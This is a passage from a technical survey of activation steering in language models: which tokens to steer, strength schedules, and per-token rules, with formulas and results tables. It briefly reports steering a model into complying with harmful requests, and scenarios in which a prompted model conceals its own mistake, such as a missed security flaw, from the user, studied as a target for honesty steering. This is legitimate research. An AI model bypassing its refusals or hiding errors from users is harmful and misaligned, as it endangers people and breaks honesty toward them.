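| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Steering the whole prompt produced the concept most strongly but scored poorly overall, which fits the low strength limits for this span in the first table. Steering four tokens, two at each end of the prompt, worked best on all three models. In Gemma's prompts, these four tokens belong to the chat template and are the same for every request, so the vector is never applied to the words of the question.

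These scores are the best from a grid of training settings, which favours every method somewhat. In the main test, on 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, Bao and colleagues fixed the settings beforehand. The trained vectors here also learned to prefer an answer with the concept to one without it:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
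| Full-sequence vector, strength chosen afterwards | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Full-sequence vector, trained jointly | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only vector, trained jointly | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because both vectors had the same kind of training. The gain from steering only the prompt is clear on Qwen, at 1.102 against 0.982, and small on the Gemma models. Prompting was still much better on the 9B model. The instructions were short, averaging 14 tokens for Qwen, so four tokens made up more than a quarter of the prompt. On prompts of about a thousand tokens, only Qwen kept the advantage.

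**Whether it is only a matter of strength.** A full-sequence vector acts on far more tokens, so perhaps it does more damage simply because the total push is larger. Bao and colleagues tested this by turning down its strength. They measured accuracy on arithmetic problems and, separately, the steering score when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept. For Qwen2.5-32B the results were:

| Vector and strength | Arithmetic accuracy | Score when the prompt forbids the concept |
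|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence, 100% | 6.9% | 0.925 |
| Full-sequence, 80% | 25.9% | 0.716 |
| Full-sequence, 50% | 77.6% | 0.141 |
| Prompt-only | 79.2% | 0.775 |

Halving the strength restored most of the arithmetic accuracy, so strength explains much of the damage. But the concept then mostly disappeared when the prompt forbade it, and at 80% strength the full-sequence vector was worse than the prompt-only one on both measures. All the steered models remained well below the unsteered accuracy of 97%. Some of that loss is due to formatting, because an answer that gave a correct Python program without the final number counted as wrong.

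Attention may explain the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, full-sequence steering shifted attention toward the marker at the start of the text and weakened attention among the words of the request and the answer. The prompt-only vector left the pattern mostly intact. Bao and colleagues looked at only one concept and one instruction, so this only illustrates what such rerouting might look like.

### Spreading the edits through the answer

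An engineer can also steer only some of the tokens throughout the output. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decide at random whether to steer each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from full steering. Making the text more fearful or sad required steering more tokens, and steering 70% of them kept over 75% of the full effect. These results used the strength that suited full steering. When they tuned the strength separately for each share of steered tokens, the best value tended to rise as the share fell, which is roughly consistent with β*.

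They also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, which worked less well. For fear in Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens had about twice the effect of steering the 32-token window at the same nominal ratio. But for the window, a ratio of 0.5 means that only half of the texts were steered at all. If the unsteered texts contributed nothing, the effect in the steered texts was about twice the average, roughly the same as with random steering. The result is therefore not evidence against early steering.

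The success of random steering also doesn't show that later edits are necessary. If each token is steered with a probability of one half, the chance that none of the first five is steered is 1 in 32, so nearly every randomly steered text also received some early steering.

**Choosing tokens by need.** *Right Token, Right Time* compares ways to choose which tokens to steer when the number of edits is fixed, using the same vector and strength throughout. One method steers the tokens whose activations have the lowest projection onto the desired direction. Another also keeps a running average, so it steers more when the text has been off target for a while. With the smallest numbers of edits, both methods had two to three times the effect of steering random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word. With about half of the tokens steered, the running-average method achieved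 89% to 92% of the full effect on emotions.

The choice of tokens also affected fluency. With steering against toxicity, Gemma 2 2B gave these results on ordinary instructions:

| Steering | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| Random half | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| Half with the lowest projection | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| Every token | 41.2 | 0.09 |

All versions had a repetition penalty and limits on the size of activations, so plain steering could do more damage than this.

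For image descriptions, *Steer Where It Matters* used human annotations to steer object words more strongly than background words. This kept most of the change in probabilities on the object words, where hallucinations occur. Such annotations aren't available in normal use, but the experiment shows that uniform steering has some of its effect on words that don't need it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how a prompt that asks for a trait changes later activations, and found that the size of this change also varied substantially between tokens. Some layers made almost all of their contribution to the change at the first few tokens of the question.

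### When a short span is enough

Brief edits do not always work. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim found in 2024 that steering only the first step failed to switch the language of the answer. Several explanations would reconcile this result with the later ones, and they lead to different advice.

**Strength** is the easiest to check. A strength that works when the edit is applied at every token may be far too weak when it is applied at only one, and β* indicates roughly how much stronger the single edit has to be. Zhu and Zhu chose a separate strength for each span, so their single-token edits didn't rely on a strength chosen for a longer span. An engineer who shortens the span but keeps the old strength will probably conclude, wrongly, that short spans don't work.

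But raising the strength has a limit that the formula leaves out. Many models, including Llama and Qwen, rescale each activation before computing its keys and values. If the engineer adds a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the activation, the result already has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the vector. Raising the factor to 12.8 only brings it to 0.997. Beyond this point, steering a single token more strongly has little further effect, and the only option left is to steer more tokens.

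The operator changes what steering strength means. COAST can't increase an activation's norm, so it can't apply the very large push that β* sometimes requires. Short spans often worked with COAST too, so at least some of the behaviours in those experiments didn't need such a push.

**The first word** almost completely determines some behaviours. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, the steered model begins with "Sorry" and then refuses without further steering. Complying after that opening would be odd. The first word does much less to determine the language of a text, because it may be a name or a number, and an English prompt continues to favour an English answer. This would partly explain the failure in 2024, but there must be another cause, because the first word of a maths solution hardly commits the model to a plain-text ending.

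The type of behaviour may therefore also affect whether steering a short span of tokens is enough. A model normally reads a formatting rule once in the prompt and applies it later, so a vector that imitates the instruction can work the same way. Sentiment has to show in many sentences, but each positive sentence makes the next one more likely. Steering a short span seems least promising for a behaviour that the model must produce anew each time, despite a prompt that favours something else.

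Prefix Steering computes all of its vectors at the final prompt token, where it also applies them, and this match may also help explain its success. Some of full steering's disadvantage could come from applying vectors at tokens other than the one where they were computed, rather than from the number of edits. Repeating the comparison with vectors averaged over whole responses would show how much.

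The final prompt token isn't always the best one to steer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered models to change which letter held the correct answer in the multiple-choice questions they were writing. Steering the second-to-last token had a much stronger and more stable effect than steering the last, though it could also change the question and the options. If a one-token prefix fails, a neighbouring token is worth trying before giving up on short spans.

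### Steering early to prevent collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found that early-token steering also remedies collapse. There are two reasons to expect this. First, after 1,000 generated tokens, a five-token prefix on a 60-token prompt makes up only about 0.5% of the cache, whereas full steering would have edited almost all of it. Second, once steering stops, nothing pushes the text any further, so the departure in the toy recursion shrinks if g is below 1.

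The remedy can fail if g is above 1 or if the text has already begun to repeat itself, so the engineer has to stop steering before the repetition starts. A single edit can also be too strong, as some of Belitsky and colleagues' cache edits were.

The opposite risk is that the behaviour fades once steering ends. An engineer can reasonably start by steering one token, tuning the strength for that span, and scoring each block of the full answer for behaviour and coherence. If the behaviour is weak from the start, the engineer can try a neighbouring token or a five-token prefix. If it starts well and then fades, steering a few later tokens as well makes more sense than steering more strongly at the beginning.

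Another useful test is to run the unsteered model from the first word of the steered answer, as Sinii and colleagues did. If this works as well as steering, the engineer can leave the activations unchanged.

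## Changing the steering strength as the text grows

Suppose an engineer wants a French answer to an English question. Without steering, the first word has a 2% chance of being French. If steering multiplies the odds of a French word by 150, the chance rises to 75%. After twenty words of French, the unsteered model would continue in French 98% of the time. The same steering raises this to 99.99%, which is almost no gain, but it still moves the activation in directions unrelated to French.

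The earlier words in a steered text push the model in the same direction as the vector, so starting a behaviour may take far more strength than maintaining it. A constant strength can therefore be too much late in the text. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compared several ways of lowering the strength during an answer, and later work on schedules builds on that comparison.

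### A separate vector for each step

Most methods compute one vector and reuse it at every token. Scalena and colleagues computed a new one for each step of the answer:

1. They built 30 pairs of prompts, each with four answered questions followed by a fifth question. The answers in one prompt had the property, such as being in Italian, and those in the other didn't.
2. For step i, they gave the model a prompt and the first i − 1 tokens of an answer, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.
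3. They averaged these outputs over the 30 prompts of each kind and subtracted one average from the other.

The method produces a vector Δ(i) for each step. To steer a new answer, it adds α(i)Δ(i) to the attention outputs of every head and layer at step i, with only the question in the prompt.

This narrows the gap between where a vector is computed and where it is applied, because the vector for the twentieth token is computed from the twentieth token of each example answer. But those 30 tokens are different words in different sentences, so their average may be noisy. The example answers were also short, and steps past their end have no vector. The model computed these activations without steering, so the vectors still don't reflect the effects of steering at earlier tokens.

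The Italian vectors generally became weaker at later steps, at least in the attention heads that contributed most, so the steering fades somewhat even when they are multiplied by a constant. A single fixed vector doesn't fade this way and may need a schedule that reduces the strength more steeply.

### Steering once, constantly or less and less

Scalena and colleagues tested three schedules, where c is the chosen strength and M is the number of steps:

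- **Start:** α(1) = c, and α(i) = 0 afterwards
- **Fixed:** α(i) = c at every step
- **Dim:** α(i) = c · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

With c = 2 and M = 101, the Dim schedule starts at 2, reaches 1 at step 51 and ends at 0. Its strengths sum to 101, compared with 202 at constant strength. But the engineer has to choose M in advance, so if the answer ends after 40 tokens, the strength has fallen only to 1.22.

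The model was Mistral 7B Instruct. One of the questions asked for two types of desert biomes, and steering towards Italian gave these answers:

| Schedule | Strength | Start of the answer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | "Due to the arid climate, deserts are…" | 26.75 |
| Fixed | 1 | "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono…" | 2.57 |
| Fixed | 4 | Nonsense made of Italian words | 5.09 |
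| Dim | 1 | "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono…" | 2.33 |

The single edit worked on the first word, "Due", which is Italian for "two". But "Due" is also an English word, and after an English question the unsteered model continued in English with "to the arid climate".

Results for the same question in other languages suggest this was partly bad luck. At a strength of 1.5, a single edit produced answers in French and Spanish. At 1.5 and 2, the Italian version still began with "Due to". But across all the questions, the Start schedule almost never produced the requested language, so ambiguous first words can't be the whole explanation. It did well only for safe and formal answers, which the model tends to give anyway.

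To calculate the perplexity figures, Scalena and colleagues took the answer the model gave with worked examples in its prompt, measured that answer's perplexity under the steered model, and subtracted its original perplexity. The measure therefore penalises the wrong language as well as broken text, and here the fluent English answer scored much worse than the Italian nonsense. An appendix gives different figures for the same outputs, so the small gap between Fixed and Dim at a strength of 1 means little.

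Fixed and Dim both steered well over the full set of questions. Dim kept perplexity lower at the same starting strength, but it also applied about half as much total steering over a full-length answer. Comparing a linear schedule that starts at 2 with a constant strength of 1 would test whether the shape of the schedule matters.

**Differences between properties.** A strength of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, while Chinese needed more. With Dim, language steering remained fairly robust at high strengths. Formality was much more fragile. When Scalena and colleagues steered towards formal wording on the request "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you", perplexity rose by these amounts:

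| Strength | Start | Fixed | Dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 214.8 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 1,750.8 | 402.8 |

At a strength of 4, the Fixed and Dim answers both begin with "Upon having having having". The loop starts at the second word, when the Dim schedule has barely reduced the strength. Decay can prevent over-steering late in a text, but it doesn't help if the strength is too high at the beginning. The formality classifier still labelled both loops as formal.

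### Letting the predictions set the strength

Because the best strength differed so much between properties, Scalena and colleagues proposed a rule that chooses it at every step. Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, measures how much steering would change the next word:

1. Run the model on the text so far without steering, and again with a strength of 2.
2. From each run, keep only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. Combine the two sets.
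3. Rescale both runs' probabilities so that they sum to one over this combined set.
4. Compute the KL divergence of the steered probabilities from the unsteered ones, and set the strength to

α(i) = min(KL, 2)

Suppose that an English word and an Italian word remain after the second step. At the start of the answer, the unsteered model gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the steered model gives (0.1, 0.9). Then

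KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

and the rule steers at close to full strength. Once the text has committed to Italian, the unsteered model might give (0.2, 0.8) and the steered model (0.1, 0.9). Now

KL = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04

and the strength is almost zero. The decision to keep only likely tokens can make it exactly zero. With a cutoff of 50%, both runs in the later case keep only the Italian word, since each gives it more than half of the probability. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical.

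A cutoff of 50% worked best across the tasks. A higher cutoff includes many tokens that are unlikely in both runs, which tends to make the strength too low. On the desert question in French, the rule produced French answers with cutoffs of 50%, 60% and 70%, but an English answer at 95%.

The main test steered two properties at once, such as informal wording and a particular language, with a separate strength for each. In most cases, the rule gave the best trade-off between control and perplexity. Worked examples in the prompt usually produced the right language but mostly not the other property.

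The chosen strengths generally fell sharply after the first few tokens, much faster than in the linear schedule. In Italian answers, the strength dropped once the model had written a few complete words. When Scalena and colleagues steered the model towards answering harmful requests, the strength dropped once the model had begun to comply, although some words closely related to the request still received stronger steering.

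The rule requires a lot of compute. Choosing the strength takes two forward passes, and applying it usually takes a third. Each additional property needs its own trial run. The runs may also need separate KV caches, because steering changes the keys and values of earlier tokens.

KL divergence also measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. If a contaminated vector would replace a sensible word with an irrelevant one, the divergence is large and the rule steers strongly. Capping the strength at 2 limits the damage only if 2 is safe for that vector.

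All of these results come from one 7B model and were scored by automatic classifiers instead of human raters. Zhu and Zhu later included the rule among the methods they compared with their short prefixes. The exponential schedule they tested multiplies the starting strength by exp(−t/128) at token t. The strength is still at 96% after five tokens, and the total steering over a long answer equals about 128 edits at full strength. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how a much faster decay would perform.

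### A decay over a few tokens

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used such a decay to make Gemma 2 models reason step by step. The steering vectors were single directions from a sparse autoencoder. At a constant strength of 600, the 2B model collapsed into "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 kept some of its accuracy but was still not good enough. Xie's schedule starts high and falls according to a power law:

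α(t) = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t counts from zero, and ω and k control how quickly the strength falls. With α = 400 and ω = 0.5, the strengths are:

| t | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 400 | 267 | 119 | 79 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 400 | 133 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 400 | 80 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.00006 |

The best results came from k = 3 on one maths benchmark and k = 4 on another, while k = 1 and k = 2 did worse. The first edit accounts for 62% of the total strength with k = 3 and 76% with k = 4, whatever the answer's length. These schedules are more like a one-token prefix than a gradual fade.

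Xie also rescaled each steered activation to its original length, so the huge starting strength mainly turns the activation towards the vector.

The percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SVAMP, a set of simpler ones, were:

| Condition | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| Difference in means | 12.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
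| Autoencoder direction | 16.8 | 49.1 | 68.6 |
| One extra word in the prompt | 16.4 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

Adding a single word, "Since" for the 2B model and "to" for the 9B model, worked almost as well as steering with the autoencoder direction, much as Sinii and colleagues found with "To" and "Step". Difference-in-means steering made the 9B model begin with "First", and adding that word to the prompt gave 53.9% on GSM8K. So the fast decay probably worked because these tasks needed little more than a good opening word. Its success is weak evidence for fading the strength gradually in tasks that need more.

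For formatting and language tasks, Xie followed earlier work and used no decay (k = 0). At a low constant strength, a difference-in-means vector made 95.6% of a Gemma model's answers entirely lowercase, compared with 80.0% for a written instruction. Xie didn't report results for a decaying schedule on these tasks, so constant strength may not have been necessary, but it didn't ruin the answers.

### What the theory of steering strength predicts

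Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a difference-in-means vector in a simplified model. The model has one activation for each context and a linear map from activations to words, and it matches the probabilities in its training data exactly. It has no attention and writes only one word, so it shows how a single prediction changes as the strength rises but can't represent drift.

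Each word z has a score M(z), which is its average log probability after contexts that have the target concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. Garreau's talk *Towards understanding steering strength* (2026) gives a formula for the steered probability, which is equivalent to

steered p(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In the soup example, suppose that only three words can follow "The soup was", with scores of −1 for "salty", 1 for "nice" and 2 for "delicious". Steering towards cheerfulness changes their probabilities as follows:

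| Strength | "salty" | "nice" | "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 58% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 48% | 51% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% | 89% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of a word such as "nice" rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern, while the probability of those with the highest score keeps rising until they account for nearly all of the total. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words within it, so a range of strengths favours the concept without reducing the text to a few words. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve.

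The strength at which each word's probability peaks depends on the context, which is a reason to lower the strength as the text grows. In the neutral context above, "nice" peaks at a strength of about 1.7. If the unsteered probabilities after several cheerful sentences are 10%, 60% and 30%, that peak moves to just below zero, so any positive steering makes "nice" less likely. A strength of 2, which left a mixture of words in the neutral context, now gives "delicious" a probability of 79%.

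**How damage grows.** Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage as the rise in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on the training data. Near zero it is approximately

½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of the scores among the words the model might choose, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. In the soup example, V is about 0.7 in both contexts. But raising the strength from 0 to 1 increases the total probability of the two cheerful words by 47 percentage points in the neutral context and by only 9 in the cheerful one. The late edit has much less benefit for roughly the same cost.

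If damage is measured by the square of the strength, an uneven schedule also does more damage than a constant one with the same total strength. A constant strength of 1 over 101 steps and a linear fall from 2 to 0 both sum to 101, but their squares sum to 101 and about 135. By this measure, the linear schedule does about a third more damage, so it is worth using only if early edits are sufficiently more useful than late ones. That is plausible when steering which language the text is written in, since the first few words can determine the language of the rest. It is less plausible for a behaviour that each paragraph has to show again.

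The quadratic rule breaks down at high strengths. Many models rescale activations, so a very long steering vector outweighs everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when every position is steered, increasing the strength eventually makes such a model's predictions depend only on the vector and not on the prompt, and the damage then levels off. This may partly explain why one very large edit that affects only one token can do less harm than the quadratic rule predicts.

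Their experiments on eleven language models mostly support these predictions. For individual prompts, many of the words that dominated at high strengths first rose in probability and then fell as the strength increased. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at extreme strengths. The concept's probability did not always follow the predicted S-shaped curve, partly because a punctuation mark sometimes became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

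To choose a constant strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which outputs clearly degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a limit.

An engineer could use the same procedure to measure a schedule instead of guessing one. They could save steered answers after 0, 100 and 500 tokens, continue each at several strengths, and repeat the two steps. If the best strengths were 2, 0.8 and 0.7, a schedule that drops quickly to a low constant strength would fit better than one that falls linearly to zero. The continuations have to be long enough to reveal loops, and the saved answers should come from a schedule close to the one the engineer will use.

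### When the step count is a poor guide

A schedule based on token count assumes that the need for steering falls steadily from the start of the answer. This assumption fails for behaviours that the prompt or the task keeps bringing back. *VERS* (2026), for example, steers reasoning models away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in a single answer. Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, did not have this effect.

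Under Xie's schedule with k = 4, the steering strength would have fallen to almost nothing within the first paragraph or two. Doubt might still not have returned, because a model that has written ten confident paragraphs may keep writing confidently. *VERS* shows that late steering at constant strength can remain effective, but it doesn't show that late steering is necessary. Comparing the full treatment with one that stops after the tenth paragraph would show whether it is.

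Steering doesn't always have to be applied late in a text to affect behaviour there. In Zhu and Zhu's formatting tasks, a short prefix could still influence the last line after long reasoning. They leave open what happens when a task requires control at several stages. If an answer has to be formal in its introduction, neutral in its analysis and formal again in its conclusion, the steering strength should fall and then rise, but token count alone isn't enough to tell where each part begins.

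A fixed value of M doesn't suit answers of every length. With M = 101, a linear schedule switches off a tenth of the way through a 1,000-token answer, while with M = 1,001, a 100-token answer receives nearly constant steering. The problem is worse for reasoning models, whose answers to similar questions can differ greatly in length. An engineer who knows the structure of the output can restart the schedule at each paragraph, section or conversation turn.

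The text can also move away from the target after the strength has fallen. An Italian answer might quote two sentences of English and then continue in English. A linear schedule near its end would not correct this. Dynamic Activation Composition could, since its strength would rise again if steering would change the next word. The uneven effect of prompts in *Steer Like the LLM* is another reason to doubt that the strength should decline smoothly. The running-average method in *Right Token, Right Time* tracks the text directly instead of estimating its course from the token count.

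## Setting the edit for each token from its activation

An engineer can compute the strength of each token's edit from its activation instead of the token count, so that a token gets a strong edit only if it seems to need one.

The simplest version uses only the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets each edit to a fraction of the length of the activation it changes:

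h' = h + α‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. With α = 0.3, an activation of length 10 moves by 3 and one of length 50 moves by 15. Like the fraction that Raj reports, this scaling makes strengths comparable between layers and models. But a comma in a cheerful sentence still gets the same relative edit as a comma in a gloomy one.

### Rules that use the projection

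The projection of a token's activation onto the steering vector measures how far that activation already lies in the desired direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use this projection to decide whether to edit the token and by how much.

To steer towards honesty, they have the model respond to 50 prompts twice, once with an instruction to report truthfully and once with an instruction to deflect. They average the activations over each response and fit a logistic regression, a standard classifier, to tell the honest averages from the dishonest ones. This gives a direction u and a boundary m. During generation, they compare each token's projection ρ = h · u with m and leave the token alone if it is at or above the boundary. Below the boundary, they apply one of two rules:

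Steer-to-Target-Projection: h' = h + (s − ρ)u

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)u

The target s is the average projection of the honest responses plus α times their standard deviation. The mirror rule with α = 1 moves a token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. Suppose that m is 0.5, s is 1.5 and a fixed edit would add 1.5 to every projection:

| Projection before | After a fixed edit | After the target rule | After the mirror rule |
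|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mirror rule moves the token at −1 by 3 and the token at 0.4 by 0.2. The fixed edit pushes the token at 0.6 furthest out, although it was already on the honest side. The target rule has a jump at the boundary, where a tiny difference in projection determines whether a token moves by about 1 or not at all. The mirror rule has no jump, but it sends the most dishonest tokens to the most extreme honest positions.

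Herbster and colleagues tested these rules on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. In the dishonesty scenarios, the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. For each method, they picked the layer and strength that best restored the behaviour while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. At these settings, the methods did about equally well on single answers from Llama, with honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and coherence between 87 and 89.

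Differences between the three methods were clearer in longer conversations. In 40 conversations of 10 turns with a simulated user in distress, coherence declined under the fixed edit but not under either projection rule. In 20 honesty conversations of five turns, all three methods stayed coherent. The fixed edit caused the most repetition in both tests and the mirror rule the least. Herbster and colleagues measured repetition as the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and as the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared. Both measures also rise in unsteered conversations, but in the honesty test, repetition under the mirror rule stayed close to that of the honest unsteered model.

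The fixed edit also lowered scores on three general benchmarks. The mirror rule preserved these scores best, and the target rule did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, the activations of neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule kept editing text unrelated to honesty. The mirror rule barely moves tokens just below the boundary, which probably explains why it lowered scores less.

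### Keeping the edited activation in its normal range

A token can have the right projection and still end up in a region that the model's activations never normally reach. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, therefore choose the largest edit that keeps the activation within the usual range for text with the behaviour:

1. They record activations at the last token of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and of prompts on which it doesn't. The difference in means is the steering vector v.
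2. They reduce the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of their variation.
3. They measure each activation's Mahalanobis distance from the average of the group with the behaviour. This distance counts each direction in units of the group's own spread.
4. They set the limit at the distance that covers 95% of that group.
5. At every token, they solve for the largest α that keeps h + αv within the limit. If no α does, they use the one that comes closest.

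Suppose that the group has an average of (4, 0), with a spread of 1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. The limit is a distance of 2 and the steering vector is (1, 0). The formula gives:

| Token | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 5.7 | (5.7, 2) |
| (0, 5) | 4 | (4, 5), still outside |
| (4, 0) | 2 | (6, 0) |
| (7, 0) | −1 | (6, 0) |

The rule pulls back the token at (7, 0), which is already too far out, whereas a positive constant strength would push it further. But the rule also moves the token at (4, 0), which sits exactly at the group's average, to the edge of the range. It therefore limits how far steering can go but doesn't test whether a token needs steering.

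Vogels and colleagues tested six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They scored each method by the share of undesired answers that steering corrected, with a negative score if it spoiled good answers instead. They compared their method with difference-in-means steering at two fixed strengths and with MERA, a rule that Hedström and colleagues proposed in 2025. MERA raises every token whose projection is below a threshold to exactly that threshold. On three open-ended tasks, the averages over the six models were:

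| Method | Share corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering corrected the most answers, with perplexity only slightly above that of the fixed strengths. Two fixed strengths are too few to rule out that another constant would have done as well, particularly since the weaker one did better than the stronger one.

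When the model produced only a single token, MERA did almost as well as In-Distribution Steering, with average scores of 0.32 and 0.38. In open-ended answers to the refusal prompts, its perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B rose to 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering, and some of its output was broken fragments. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to steering strengths that were too high. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average strength on the refusal task was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering. They had also calibrated MERA's threshold on a dataset of spam text messages, so the calibration may have contributed to the collapse as much as MERA's rule did.

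In-Distribution Steering has a similar weakness. Vogels and colleagues avoided recording activations at answer letters because those might be distributed differently from activations at prompt tokens. But the method applies a range measured at the last prompt token to every generated token, and activations there might also be distributed differently. For example, the activation at an ordinary comma in a good answer may fall outside that range.

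### Learning when to intervene

The next method separates the decision to steer from the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a gate g that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token. They combine it with any steering method:

h' = (1 − g)h + g · steered(h)

If the steering method adds αv to the activation h, gating the edit by g gives h + gαv. A gate of 0.9 applies 90% of the edit, and a gate of 0.02 applies 2%.

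For reducing toxicity, the gate is a logistic regression at each layer, trained on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. It estimates the probability that an activation comes from toxic text. The steering vector comes from a separate comparison between toxic sentences and examples of the desired behaviour. This separation matters when the desired behaviour is narrow. If the target is a refusal, for instance, the gate should still leave ordinary text unchanged instead of steering it towards refusal.

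They compared methods at settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The shares of toxic output were:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with the gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The gate lets the engineer raise the overall strength without degrading harmless text. However, both limits concern harmless text, so these figures don't measure whether the steered answers to toxic prompts were still well written.

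One example suggests that a gate can protect neutral text but still leave the targeted text with an edit strong enough to derail it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, which they used as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given a neutral story about an old man, the gated model continued the story, while the ungated model switched to writing about computer code. But given a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model wrote "He lives in the file" and went on about text files.

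### Learning how strongly to steer

A gate can recognise toxic text without knowing what strength would fix it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength directly. They keep a steering vector d fixed at each layer and compute its strength from the activation:

α = c · h + b

Training adjusts only c and b, to make the model more likely to write ten example answers that show the desired behaviour. Suppose c is (0.5, −0.1) and b is 0.2. A token with activation (2, 4) gets a strength of 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. A token with activation (−1, 3) gets −0.6, so the vector pushes it in the opposite direction.

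They compared this method with the gate from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* and with a fixed strength on 11 tasks, including solving maths problems step by step, translating and avoiding repetition. With difference-in-means vectors, the average accuracies were:

| Strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.8% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
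| Gate | 48.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Learned from context | 58.6% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 87.2% |

The gate did no better than a fixed strength here, which seems to contradict the toxicity results, but the two tests measure different things. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues mix text that needs steering with text that doesn't, and a gate can tell them apart. Hsu and colleagues score whether the model performs the target task on prompts that call for it, so there is little to gain from steering less. They also suggest that using one overall strength for all layers limits the gate. The fixed method has the same limitation, so part of the advantage of learned strengths may come from adapting to layers instead of tokens.

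The benefit depended heavily on the task. With vectors from a more elaborate classifier, learned strengths raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for avoiding repetition and by 34 for maths. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points for positive sentiment and fell by nearly 5 points for a pompous writing style. A fixed strength may be adequate for a tone that runs through the whole text.

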